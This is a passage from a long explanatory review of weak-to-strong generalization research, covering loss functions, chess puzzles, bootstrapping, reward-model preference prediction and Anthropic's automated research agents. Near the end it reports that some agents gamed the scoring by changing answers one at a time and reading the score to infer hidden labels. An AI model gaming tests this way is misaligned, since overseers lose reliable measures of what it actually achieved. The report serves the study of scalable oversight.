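The product loss multiplies the probabilities that the student and supervisor give to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a weak label of 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the target is

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

If the supervisor's probability is 0.5, the target equals the student's own prediction and the label has no effect. The product loss consistently beat plain fine-tuning on the two datasets the team tried, but by much less than the confidence loss did. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, and the researchers thought it might be adapted for tasks that involve writing text. A version using the geometric mean of the two probabilities gave no improvement.

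Three other methods did not improve on plain fine-tuning. In the first, the researchers trained a linear probe on the student before fine-tuning all its layers, hoping to preserve more of what it had learned in pretraining. In the second, they had students rephrase each question and rewarded them for giving the same answer to both versions. The third used a loss that other researchers had designed for data with many wrong labels. Bootstrapping, which passes supervision up a chain of models, gave only small gains on language tasks but worked better on chess.

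These experiments were preliminary. Some used only a few datasets, and the team didn't tune every method carefully. With more work, some of the failed methods might give different results, as the product loss later did.

### Later tests on open models

In 2024, EleutherAI ran an early test of the confidence loss outside OpenAI, using a small Qwen model to supervise an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Its researchers set a to 0.5 and scored the models by how reliably they ranked correct examples above incorrect ones, instead of by accuracy. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of 21 datasets.

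The confidence loss won 16 of the 21 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, it would win at least that many only about 1.3% of the time. But tests that also account for the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The wins must have been mostly small, or some of the losses fairly large. EleutherAI's researchers called the evidence for a benefit weak.

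Other changes did no better. Neither an entropy penalty nor training only on examples where the student's confidence was low was convincingly better than plain fine-tuning. The researchers also used the trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve results. Simple classifiers trained on the student's internal activations did poorly on many datasets, whether used to make predictions, remove doubtful labels or replace all the labels. The researchers concluded that plain fine-tuning might already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks.

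EleutherAI's result is consistent with OpenAI's. Under EleutherAI's rough assumptions about GPT-4's size, pretraining the student model took about 1/60,000 of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4. In OpenAI's chart, the confidence loss made little difference at that scale.

Other researchers have since adopted the loss. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses it as the normal way to train students, while other papers use it as a baseline for new methods. Its record as a baseline is mixed. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested it on image and text classification in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. It raised accuracy from 66.8% to 68.3% on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, but did worse than plain fine-tuning in six of seven text comparisons.

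Some of those differences are large only when measured as PGR. On Amazon reviews, with a Qwen supervisor and student, PGR fell from 53% to 27%, but accuracy fell only from 68.6% to 68.2%, because the supervisor and the ceiling were less than two points apart. In the more informative comparison, with the largest student, a half-billion-parameter supervisor labeled medical exam questions for a 70-billion-parameter student, and PGR was about 17% with either loss. However, the supervisor had trained on exams from a different country and got only about 26% of the questions right, so its labels gave the student very little useful information.

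*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is a closer comparison because it uses OpenAI's code and datasets. The table gives the PGR for five ways of training the paper's 14-billion-parameter student. The last is the paper's own method.

| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Plain | Confidence loss | Product loss | Reverse KL | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 46% | 61% | 59% | 48% | 65% |
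| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 45% | 59% | 58% | 50% | 71% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 21% | 27% | 28% | 31% | 35% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 21% | 21% | 36% | 31% | 45% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 4% | −11% | −16% | 6% | 15% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 18% | 33% | 32% | 34% | 41% |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases, made no real difference in one and hurt in one. It hurt on BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, where the student scored 62.2%, below its supervisor's 64.9%. With plain fine-tuning, that student had beaten its supervisor by only one point, so it was right in barely more than half of their disagreements. Rewarding it for keeping its own answers would then have strengthened nearly as many mistakes as correct predictions. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the confidence loss helped on BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor, where the plain student's lead was only two points.

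The product loss did about as well as the confidence loss here, and much better on CosmosQA with the Qwen supervisor. OpenAI's preliminary finding that the product loss was clearly inferior may not hold for other models.

Reverse KL was the only one of the three alternative losses in the table that beat plain fine-tuning every time. Losses of this kind swap the roles of student and supervisor in the formula. The simplest version, reverse cross-entropy, is

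loss = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

If the weak label q is 0.5, reverse cross-entropy has the same value whatever the student predicts, so the label has no influence on the student. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student's prediction toward 0.5. If the label is 0.55 and the student predicts 0.9, plain fine-tuning pushes the prediction down, while reverse cross-entropy pushes it up a little.

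In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove that a student's expected error is at most its supervisor's error, minus a measure of their disagreement, plus a remainder. When the remainder is small, the student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least about as much as they disagree. Their analysis also suggests that students gain more when their predictions are more certain, which the confidence loss encourages. In their experiments, combining ordinary and reverse cross-entropy consistently improved the students.

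However, confidence is useful only to the extent that it tracks accuracy. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidence signals are often badly calibrated on complex tasks, where a model can assign high confidence to a fluent but wrong answer. The selective method in the table tries to address this by training the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions.

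This gave the best result in all six cases, but the student needs correct labels to learn which questions it can answer. The researchers took these labels from ARC, a separate set of science questions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also reports how well this ability transferred to other tasks, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The score was 89 on SciQ, another set of science questions, about 80 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, and 48 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

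## Chess puzzles

Larger students recovered a larger share of the gap above their supervisors on the language tasks, but on chess puzzles Burns and colleagues found that this share, the performance gap recovered (PGR), fell as the student grew with a given supervisor. Some chess students also performed worse after fine-tuning than before it.

### Writing the best move

The puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess website. Each consists of a position and the sequence of best moves that solves it, but the researchers asked the models only for the first move. They presented the position as a list of the moves played so far, in ordinary chess notation, and the model had to write the next one.

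The paper's easy example, a puzzle with a difficulty rating of 695, starts at Black's 22nd move. White has just put a rook on c1, where it attacks Black's queen. The answer is Qxc1+, in which the queen captures the rook and gives check. White's bishop can take the queen, but this unblocks Black's rook, which can then deliver checkmate. The hard example, rated 2253, comes 42 moves into a game. Its answer is Qf5, a queen move that neither captures anything nor gives check.

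Lichess puzzle ratings are Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Lichess treats each attempt as a game between a person and a puzzle, so a puzzle's rating rises when people fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. On the standard scale, a player rated 400 points above a puzzle should solve it about ten times in eleven.

Of the three main tasks, only chess required the models to generate an answer instead of choosing between two. A chess position often has thirty or more legal moves, and usually only one counts as correct, so a student that doesn't copy its supervisor's wrong move can easily pick another wrong one. The labels were also less informative than the soft labels used for the language tasks, because each gave only the supervisor's most likely move and not the probability the supervisor assigned to it.

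The models' pretraining data included many chess games in the same notation as the puzzles, limited to players rated 1800 or higher. Those games record the moves people played, which were not always the best ones, so pretraining helped prepare the models for the puzzles but did not directly teach them to solve them.

The researchers trained each supervisor on 50,000 randomly chosen puzzles with correct answers. The student then trained on the supervisor's labels for another 50,000 puzzles. Training lasted five epochs in batches of 32, or about 7,800 updates, with no early stopping. The researchers tested every model on a further 5,000 puzzles, so the standard error of a score is at most 0.7 percentage points.

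### Results with plain fine-tuning

With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero and accuracy hardly changed with student size. PGR rose substantially with better supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

PGR fell with student size partly because larger students had a higher ceiling, so it dropped even when accuracy stayed flat. In those cases, the larger students' additional chess ability went unused. In the 2023 version of their paper, Burns and colleagues noted that accuracy might even be starting to fall for the largest students, but they left this remark out of the 2024 version.

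The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On all three kinds of task, they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must sometimes have given the same wrong answer. This is stronger evidence of copying in chess, where they chose the same wrong move out of many, than on a yes-or-no task, where any two models that both get a question wrong give the same answer.

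Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, as on the language tasks. Under the smallest supervisors, though, this lower agreement did not make them noticeably more accurate, so they must often have replaced the supervisor's move with a different wrong one.

*Trust Functions* also uses Lichess puzzles, with openly available models, and some of its results are very different from OpenAI's. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 6.9% of the test puzzles. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 38.1% when trained on that model's labels and 39.9% when trained on correct answers, a PGR of about 95%. With OLMo models, the results were closer to OpenAI's. The supervisor solved 28.5% and the 13-billion-parameter student solved 38.3%, against a ceiling of 54.5%, for a PGR of 38%.

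The Qwen figure is probably high in part because these students had much more to learn about the task. All the models in *Trust Functions* scored 0% before fine-tuning. A 1.7-billion-parameter student still scored under 2% after training on 5,000 correct answers, but nearly 19% after training on 10,000. Even a wrong move from a weak supervisor may be useful at that stage, because it is usually a plausible answer in the right form. OpenAI's models had already learned the notation in pretraining, so bad labels could teach them less and could damage more of what they had learned.

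### Students worse than the untuned model

Because OpenAI's models could already continue a chess game, the researchers could test them on the puzzles without fine-tuning. Larger untuned models scored higher. In some cases, a large student trained by a much weaker supervisor scored below the untuned version of the same model.

PGR doesn't show this, because its formula leaves out the untuned score. Suppose a supervisor solves 10% of the puzzles, the untuned large model solves 35%, and the same model trained on correct labels solves 80%. If the student trained on weak labels solves 25%, its PGR is 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. The student beats its supervisor but solves fewer puzzles than the untuned model, so the developer would have got better results without the weak training.

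Weak supervision is meant to use imperfect labels to bring out what a strong model already knows. The chess students could use some of that knowledge before fine-tuning, and training on a weak model's moves made them use less of it. Fine-tuning on puzzles probably also helped by shifting the models from predicting what a person would play toward finding the best move, but with a very weak supervisor, the bad moves in the labels could outweigh that benefit. Outperforming the supervisor is therefore a weak test on any task that the strong model can already attempt. Burns and colleagues made a similar comparison on some language tasks by prompting the models.

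Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, observed a much larger loss on mathematics problems. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter student on solutions written by a half-billion-parameter teacher that solved about 40% of the test problems. One pass through these solutions cut the student's score by 32 points, to roughly the teacher's level.

The loss depended on the training method. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions, and training adjusts it according to the probability the teacher assigns to each word or word fragment. The student reached 77.7% when trained this way with the same teacher. OpenAI's chess students trained on their supervisors' answers, as in the method that caused the loss, although a chess answer is one move and a mathematics solution can run to many lines.

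### Bootstrapping

Plain fine-tuning worked reasonably well across small gaps in chess and badly across large ones, so Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in several small steps. This is bootstrapping, an old proposal in alignment research: people align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a more capable one, and continue upward. Each of OpenAI's chains had two intermediate models:

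1. The researchers fine-tuned the smallest model on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers.
2. This model labeled 50,000 new puzzles, and a somewhat larger model trained on its answers.
3. The second model labeled another 50,000 puzzles for a third, larger model.
4. The third model labeled a final 50,000 for the largest model, the one they wanted to improve.

Only the first 50,000 puzzles came with correct answers. The new puzzles at each step matter because a model that relabeled its own training puzzles would often repeat the answers it had trained on. The final student trained on 50,000 puzzles, the same number as it would have without the intermediate models, so it did not benefit from a larger training set of its own.

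Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size with bootstrapping, whereas it leveled off under plain fine-tuning as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

An invented example shows why small steps can help. A supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and three successively larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If a direct jump to the largest model has a PGR of 10%, that model solves 26%. If each small step instead has a PGR of 40%, the three models solve 28%, about 41% and about 56%.

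Real chains may perform worse than this. OpenAI measured the PGR of small steps using supervisors trained on correct answers, whereas the intermediate models in a chain were trained on another model's labels, including its mistakes. In the 2024 version of the paper, Burns and colleagues also raised the possibility of model collapse, in which models deteriorate as they train on other models' output.

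In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on the preference data. Burns and colleagues suggest that this is because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student grew, so small steps had no particular advantage. They said in 2023 that this "makes sense intuitively" and in 2024 called it a conjecture.

Variation in PGR with the size of the gap can't be the full explanation, because repeated steps should help even if PGR is the same for every gap. For example, with a supervisor at 60%, ceilings of 70%, 80% and 90%, and a constant PGR of 50%, a direct jump takes the largest model to 75%, while three steps take it to about 81%. If real chains gain much less than this example predicts, the intermediate models are probably worse supervisors than their scores suggest. They may have kept the mistakes that are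 easiest for a larger model to copy.

Bao and colleagues found some evidence for this in their mathematics experiments. They gave only their smallest model specialized training against correct answers, then used on-policy distillation to pass its skill up through larger models, of up to 14 billion parameters. All eight chains did worse than training the student directly from the smallest model. At 14 billion parameters, for example, the student scored 76.8% when trained through the full chain and 77.7% when trained directly.

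The differences were small, from half a point to just under three points, and each setup ran once, but they all went in the same direction. In the most telling comparison, the three-billion-parameter student did slightly better with the smallest model as its teacher (61.4%) than with the intermediate model (60.4%), even though the smallest model solved only 39.8% of the test problems itself and the intermediate model solved 53.0%.

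Other results are more favorable. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that adding one intermediate model improved the final student, Mistral-7B. *Trust Functions* reports that training a chain of Qwen models on chess puzzles helped a little with plain fine-tuning and considerably more when the researchers filtered the labels at each step. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles that students of three sizes solved.

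| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, directly from the 0.6-billion model | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Plain, through a chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Filtered, directly from the 0.6-billion model | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered, through a chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct answers | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

The filter is a small network that uses a supervisor's internal activity to predict whether the supervisor's move is correct. About 95% of the labels it kept from the smallest model were correct. However, the researchers trained it on puzzles with known answers, so a developer would need some reliable labels to build one.

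Students trained on filtered weak labels beat students trained on the same number of puzzles with correct answers, but the filter also determined which puzzles the students saw. When the researchers kept the filter's selection for the direct 14-billion-parameter student and replaced every label with the correct answer, the student scored 43.6%, nearly the same as with the filtered labels. Most of the advantage therefore came from the selection of puzzles.

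The filter favored easier puzzles, but this doesn't explain the gain for the largest students. A random selection of weakly labeled puzzles with the same mix of difficulties raised the 4-billion-parameter student from 27.0% to 29.7% but lowered the 14-billion-parameter student from 38.1% to 35.9%.

### Training only on easy puzzles

A supervisor will often be right about easy examples and wrong about hard ones. A student trained on its labels for hard examples therefore trains on wrong labels and gets little correct guidance where it most needs it. Burns and colleagues isolated the lack of guidance by training models only on easy examples, with correct labels. They call this easy-to-hard generalization.

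Chess suits the test because every puzzle has a difficulty rating. The researchers tried six maximum ratings for "easy" puzzles, from 800 to 1300, and counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard. They trained models on 50,000 easy puzzles for each maximum except the lowest, which had only 25,000 available. For comparison, they also trained models on hard puzzles and on puzzles of every difficulty, and tested the models without fine-tuning.

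Models trained on easy puzzles had a higher average score than the untuned models, and they did well overall even when trained only on puzzles rated up to 800. On the hard puzzles, however, they scored about the same as the untuned models or slightly worse.

At the 900 and 1200 cutoffs, models often beat their untuned versions on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, well above any in their training sets, but did worse than them on the hardest puzzles. All the labels were correct, so copied errors cannot explain these results. Training on easy puzzles seems to have shifted the models toward the kinds of moves that solve easy puzzles.

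A developer who could check only the easier answers would see scores improve without knowing that the harder answers hadn't improved. Weak supervision raises a similar concern, because average accuracy can rise even if accuracy doesn't improve on the examples that the supervisor can't judge.

The ratings are an imperfect measure of how difficult the puzzles were for the models. They describe how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to give only the first move. Some puzzles that are hard for people may be easy for a language model, and vice versa.

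The language datasets mostly lack difficulty ratings, so the team rated each example by the smallest model that answered it correctly, provided every larger model did too. Including harder examples in a training set of fixed size generally raised accuracy, although large models trained only on easy examples often did well. In a preliminary version of the experiment, GPT-4 judged which of two questions was easier. Training on the easiest 30% or 50% generalized very well to harder questions, but noisy judgments may have let some hard questions into the easy set.

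Later studies disagree about how far such training carries over. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters on questions ranging from third-grade science to college level. Models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. According to the paper, hard questions also cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes, so easy data can be the better choice even when performance on hard questions matters most.

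*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion, finding only limited transfer in either direction. Neither easy nor hard training data alone was enough to cover the full range of difficulty. The earlier paper measures difficulty mainly by human standards such as school grade, while the later one uses model performance, which may explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI's chess results partly fit both papers, since training on easy puzzles helped with puzzles rated several hundred points above the training range but not with the hardest ones.

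## Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer

Predicting people's preferences was the closest of the three main tasks to how OpenAI trained its own products, and it gave the poorest results. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, student models trained with plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between their supervisors and the strong ceiling. Training the students on the text of the answers before fine-tuning raised that figure. In 2026, AI agents at Anthropic recovered nearly the whole gap on a similar task with public data, although one of their methods made no clear difference on a production model.

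### From two scores to a probability

A reward model takes a conversation and one possible answer, and gives the answer a numerical score. The researchers made one by replacing the layer that a language model uses to choose its next word with a layer that has a single output. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other, and better answers should get higher scores than worse ones.

To compare answers A and B, the researchers run the model once on each and take the difference between the scores, d. The sigmoid function then turns the difference into a probability:

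d = score of A − score of B

probability that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's, and approaches 0 as it falls further below.

Suppose a user asks how to get a coffee stain out of a wool jumper. Answer A suggests cool water and a mild detergent, and answer B suggests bleach, which ruins wool. The weak supervisor scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.45), or about 0.69. The student trains on this probability as a soft label.

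If the student begins with scores of 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, its probability for A is about 0.38. Training on the label with the same cross-entropy loss as the language tasks raises A's score and lowers B's.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Reversing the order of the answers changes the probability from 0.69 to 0.31, so the order can't affect which answer the model predicts people will prefer. Scoring each answer separately also suits reinforcement learning, where each answer the assistant writes needs a score.

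### ChatGPT's own training data

The language and chess tasks stood in for work that people might one day have to supervise, but training a reward model on human comparisons is an actual step in RLHF. OpenAI had already used these comparisons to train reward models for ChatGPT. If weak judgments were enough to train a good reward model, that model could score answers that the judges couldn't assess.

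The comparisons came from several datasets. Each item has a conversation that ends with a user message, along with several candidate answers and a person's choice between two of them. The data are proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment or check which kinds of comparison the students got wrong.

"Ground truth" is also looser here than on the other tasks, such as chess puzzles, which have a best move. The correct label for a comparison is whichever answer a particular person preferred, and another person might have chosen differently. Even an excellent judge of answers would therefore score below 100%.

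The researchers trained each supervisor on half of the comparisons and used it to label the other half for the student. Students trained for one epoch in batches of 220, without early stopping.

Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the reward models predicted people's choices, but didn't use any of the models to train an assistant. Training one would have been a severe test, because reinforcement learning pushes the assistant toward whatever scores well, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. The researchers listed this as a question for future work.

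### About a tenth of the gap

With plain fine-tuning, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually around 10%. It almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size. If a supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 75%, a PGR of 10% would put the student at 61.5%.

Small gaps were nearly as hard to close as large ones, which may be why bootstrapping helped on chess but not here.

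Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often, as on the other tasks, but this did little to improve their accuracy. If the student in the example above disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of the comparisons and is 1.5 points more accurate, it is right in about 54% of those disagreements, only slightly better than chance.

The summary chart at the front of the paper uses a GPT-2-level supervisor for all three tasks. The student is GPT-4 for language and chess but a GPT-3.5-level model for preferences, so the chart doesn't compare the same student across tasks.

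Overfitting to the supervisor explains part of the poor result. Stopping each student's training when it was most accurate, which requires ground truth, would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 15 on the language tasks. The typical preference student would still have recovered only about 15% of the gap, so training for too long was not the only cause.

### Training on the answers without their rankings

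Burns and colleagues suspected that the student model did not represent answer quality prominently enough for weak labels to bring it out. Earlier research suggested that training on unlabeled text could help. A language model trained only to predict the text of online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is positive or negative, even without labels.

The researchers first trained the base model to predict the text of every conversation in the preference data, with each candidate answer attached in turn. They called this generative fine-tuning, and it didn't use the information about which answers people had preferred. They then turned the model into a reward model and trained it on the weak labels.

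A similar step was already standard for reward models, which developers usually build from a model trained on examples of good behavior. OpenAI needed no new examples because it reused the text of the comparisons. That text included the answers people had ranked worst, so in principle it gave the student no information about which answer in a pair people preferred.

Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. It also made reward models trained on ground truth more accurate, so the researchers measured the gain against a new ceiling that included the same fine-tuning. A higher ceiling lowers PGR. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the improved student 65%, the old ceiling 75% and the new one 77%, PGR is 33% against the old ceiling and 29% against the new one. In the original experiment, the student and the ceiling model received the extra fine-tuning, but the supervisor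 did not. PGR also rose in a second version where the supervisor received it too.

Combining generative fine-tuning with early stopping at the best point according to ground truth brought PGR to about 30–40%. Burns and colleagues say this would make the preference results competitive with those for language and chess. That comparison is somewhat generous, because the main language and chess results didn't use ground truth to decide when to stop. Without this early stopping, the separate figures suggest a PGR of about 20–30% for preferences, still two or three times the original result.

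The researchers also warn that some of the answers may have been written by people or by models stronger than the student. Learning to predict such text could teach the student what a high-quality answer looks like, even without rankings. Developers of a superhuman assistant would have no better system to supply examples, so the method might help them less. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with answers from weaker models only, but leave that for later.

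### Repeating the task with public data

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* follows nearly the same procedure with public preference data and open models. Its supervisors have 1 billion (Llama) or 1.7 billion (Qwen) parameters, and its students have 8 billion. The table shows the results, averaged over three runs, of plain fine-tuning on three datasets about how helpful answers are.

| Dataset | Models | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
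|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 32% |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen | 75.7% | 72.7% | 79.2% | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Llama | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 99% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Qwen | 71.1% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 73% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen | 77.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% | −89% |

The accuracies behind these PGR figures barely differ. For Qwen on Anthropic Helpful, the whole gap is about a quarter of a point, while the standard error on a test of that size is nearly one point, so the PGR of 173% is meaningless. The two HelpSteer3 rows, where the gaps are largest, are the most informative. One student beat its supervisor by 1.7 points, and the other fell 3 points below its own.

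This suggests that student models don't reliably beat their supervisors at predicting preferences, even when a small model already predicts them fairly well. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure of 10%, which came from models that differed far more in size.

The confidence loss, which worked well on the language tasks, did not reliably help either. It lowered the accuracy of all three Llama students in the table by as much as 3.8 points and raised that of all three Qwen students by at most 1.3 points.

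The paper focuses on whether a student's gains carry over to other preference data. When the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 judged comparisons from UltraFeedback, it recovered half the gap between its supervisor and a strong model trained on HelpSteer3's correct labels. On Anthropic Helpful, it recovered only 18% of the gap and scored 54.4%, not much better than guessing. Adding a penalty that kept the student's internal activity close to that of the pretrained model raised this score to 61.2%, about the same as training on correct labels.

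### Training an assistant on imperfect preferences

Jeon and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 experiments maximized the accuracy of predicted preferences but didn't use them to align a model. In later work, they used preferences predicted by half-billion-parameter supervisors to train a seven-billion-parameter student without a separate reward model. The supervisors were trained on one kind of preference data and then labeled another. In that setting, letting the student learn how much weight to give each of several supervisors improved results by 33% over the best alternative.

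In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model in full reinforcement learning. Collin Burns and Jan Leike, who had both worked on the OpenAI study, co-wrote the paper. The pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 labeled 5,000 comparisons itself, with no weak supervisor. An algorithm searched for a set of labels in which the model could predict each label from the others and no answer was labeled both better and worse than the same alternative.

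The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. On average, the two did equally well. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and the other scored higher on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they may not match how people would rate the assistants.

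Another experiment in the paper shows how unreliable human preference labels can be. On the public Alpaca dataset, a model trained on labels from single annotators agreed with the majority vote of four people 65.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a model trained on labels found by the algorithm.

But the method works only for preferences that the model can infer without labels. The researchers invented a person who likes poems that mention the sun, and the algorithm did no better than chance at predicting this person's choices. Even a few poor labels would have contained some information about that taste, which is a reason to keep a weak supervisor.

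### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Wen and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2026, is the main later study of preference prediction with a weak supervisor. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because there was a substantial gap between the two models, the small one did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours.

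The training comparisons came from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test used unseen comparisons from both, plus comparisons from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which neither model had trained on. To do well, a method had to work on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of comparison.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods:

- training on all the weak labels;
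- training only on the labels of which the supervisor was most confident;
- training the student on labels it produced itself, without the supervisor;
- using reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge.

The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents then worked on the problem and reached 0.97 in five days.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and could propose ideas, write code and train models as it chose. They shared findings on a forum and worked for a combined 800 hours.

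Each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or changing how much weight each example gets. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without different starting points soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps.

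### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.93, relies on a simple test of consistency. If a model really judges answer A to be better than answer B, it should say so whichever answer it reads first. The method has five main steps:

1. The agent's program shows the strong model each pair of answers in both orders and records its internal activity. It then looks for a pattern in that activity that gives confident verdicts which stay the same when the order changes. This technique, contrast-consistent search, comes from a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and others, and needs no labels.
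2. The pattern separates better answers from worse ones but doesn't indicate which side is which. The program picks the side that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. It builds a new training set in which examples appear more often if the pattern and the weak supervisor confidently agree. Where they disagree, an example rarely appears.
4. The strong model makes one ordinary training pass through this set.
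5. The program makes small random changes to the model and moves it in the directions that make its verdicts more confident and less dependent on order. This step needs no labels either.

The program repeats all this 16 times from different random starting points and averages the resulting predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

The weak supervisor has a much smaller role here than in OpenAI's experiments. Its labels determine which side of the pattern means "better" and help select and label examples for one training pass. Much of the remaining supervision comes from the strong model's own consistency.

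The method also wouldn't carry over directly to OpenAI's reward models. They score each answer separately, so the order of the answers never affects which one scores higher. Any reward model, good or bad, would therefore pass a test of whether order matters.

### Why 0.97 is not comparable with 10%

The 10% PGR on OpenAI's task and the agents' 97% come from different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure improvement on OpenAI's. OpenAI studied what a student learns from weak labels, while Wen and colleagues allowed any way of drawing out the strong model's abilities, including methods that barely use the labels. The two tests also used different comparisons, and part of the Anthropic test came from datasets that neither model had trained on.

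OpenAI's models all came from one family, whereas the student in the Anthropic study was two generations newer than its supervisor, which had already been trained as a chat assistant. PGR depends on the gap between the particular supervisor and ceiling used, so neither study's figure shows what its methods would have achieved with the other's models.

The agents could also have their predictions scored any number of times, so part of the 0.97 probably comes from fitting that particular test.

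The fairest comparison is with the 0.23 that the two researchers reached on the same test with the same models. That comparison is still uneven, because the agents worked for 800 hours and could build on the researchers' code.

Some agents also cheated by changing their answer to one test question at a time, resubmitting, and working out the correct label from whether the score rose. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later study of other safety problems, Chen, Wen and Kirchner hid one test for each problem from the agents. The agents' leading methods still outperformed the untrained models on all ten hidden tests.

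### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers next applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematics and code, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice what the human-tuned methods had achieved there. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much poorer for code.

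The researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, and its half-point gain was within the noise. Accounts differ on which method it was. Anthropic's announcement says it was the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the winning method failed in production. The technical write-up, however, says it was the method that had scored 0.78. That method estimates how likely the weak supervisor is to be wrong about each example and weighs the supervisor's label against the strong model's initial judgment. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed to transfer, but not whether the 0.97 method would have done better.

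The researchers attribute the failure to the initial judgments. On the production data, Sonnet 4's base model showed preferences between the two answers that were too slight to correct many wrong labels. The researchers had only asked it to choose between A and B immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have produced a stronger signal.

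## How much the students already knew

Weak supervision is supposed to bring out what a strong student model learned in pretraining, so the results depend on what that pretraining covered. Burns and colleagues warned that their students may have been unusually well prepared, because the pretraining text probably included human-level answers to tasks much like the test tasks. They called this problem pretraining leakage.

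Their example is SciQ, a set of school-level science questions. GPT-4's pretraining data very likely contained similar questions, at least implicitly. For instance, someone on a web forum might have asked how the lungs absorb oxygen and received an answer that named the alveoli. This problem is broader than test questions appearing in training data, because seeing a slightly different version of the task can also help a model.

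A superhuman model would have no such examples of its superhuman abilities, because no person could have written them. It might instead have acquired those abilities through reinforcement learning, or as a by-product of learning to predict its data. Burns and colleagues expect abilities acquired in these ways to be harder to bring out. If they are right, the performance gap recovered (PGR) on a task like SciQ is higher than the same method would achieve with a superhuman model. They didn't measure how much leakage raised their scores, but several of their experiments give some idea of how much the students knew beforehand.

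### Prompting instead of training

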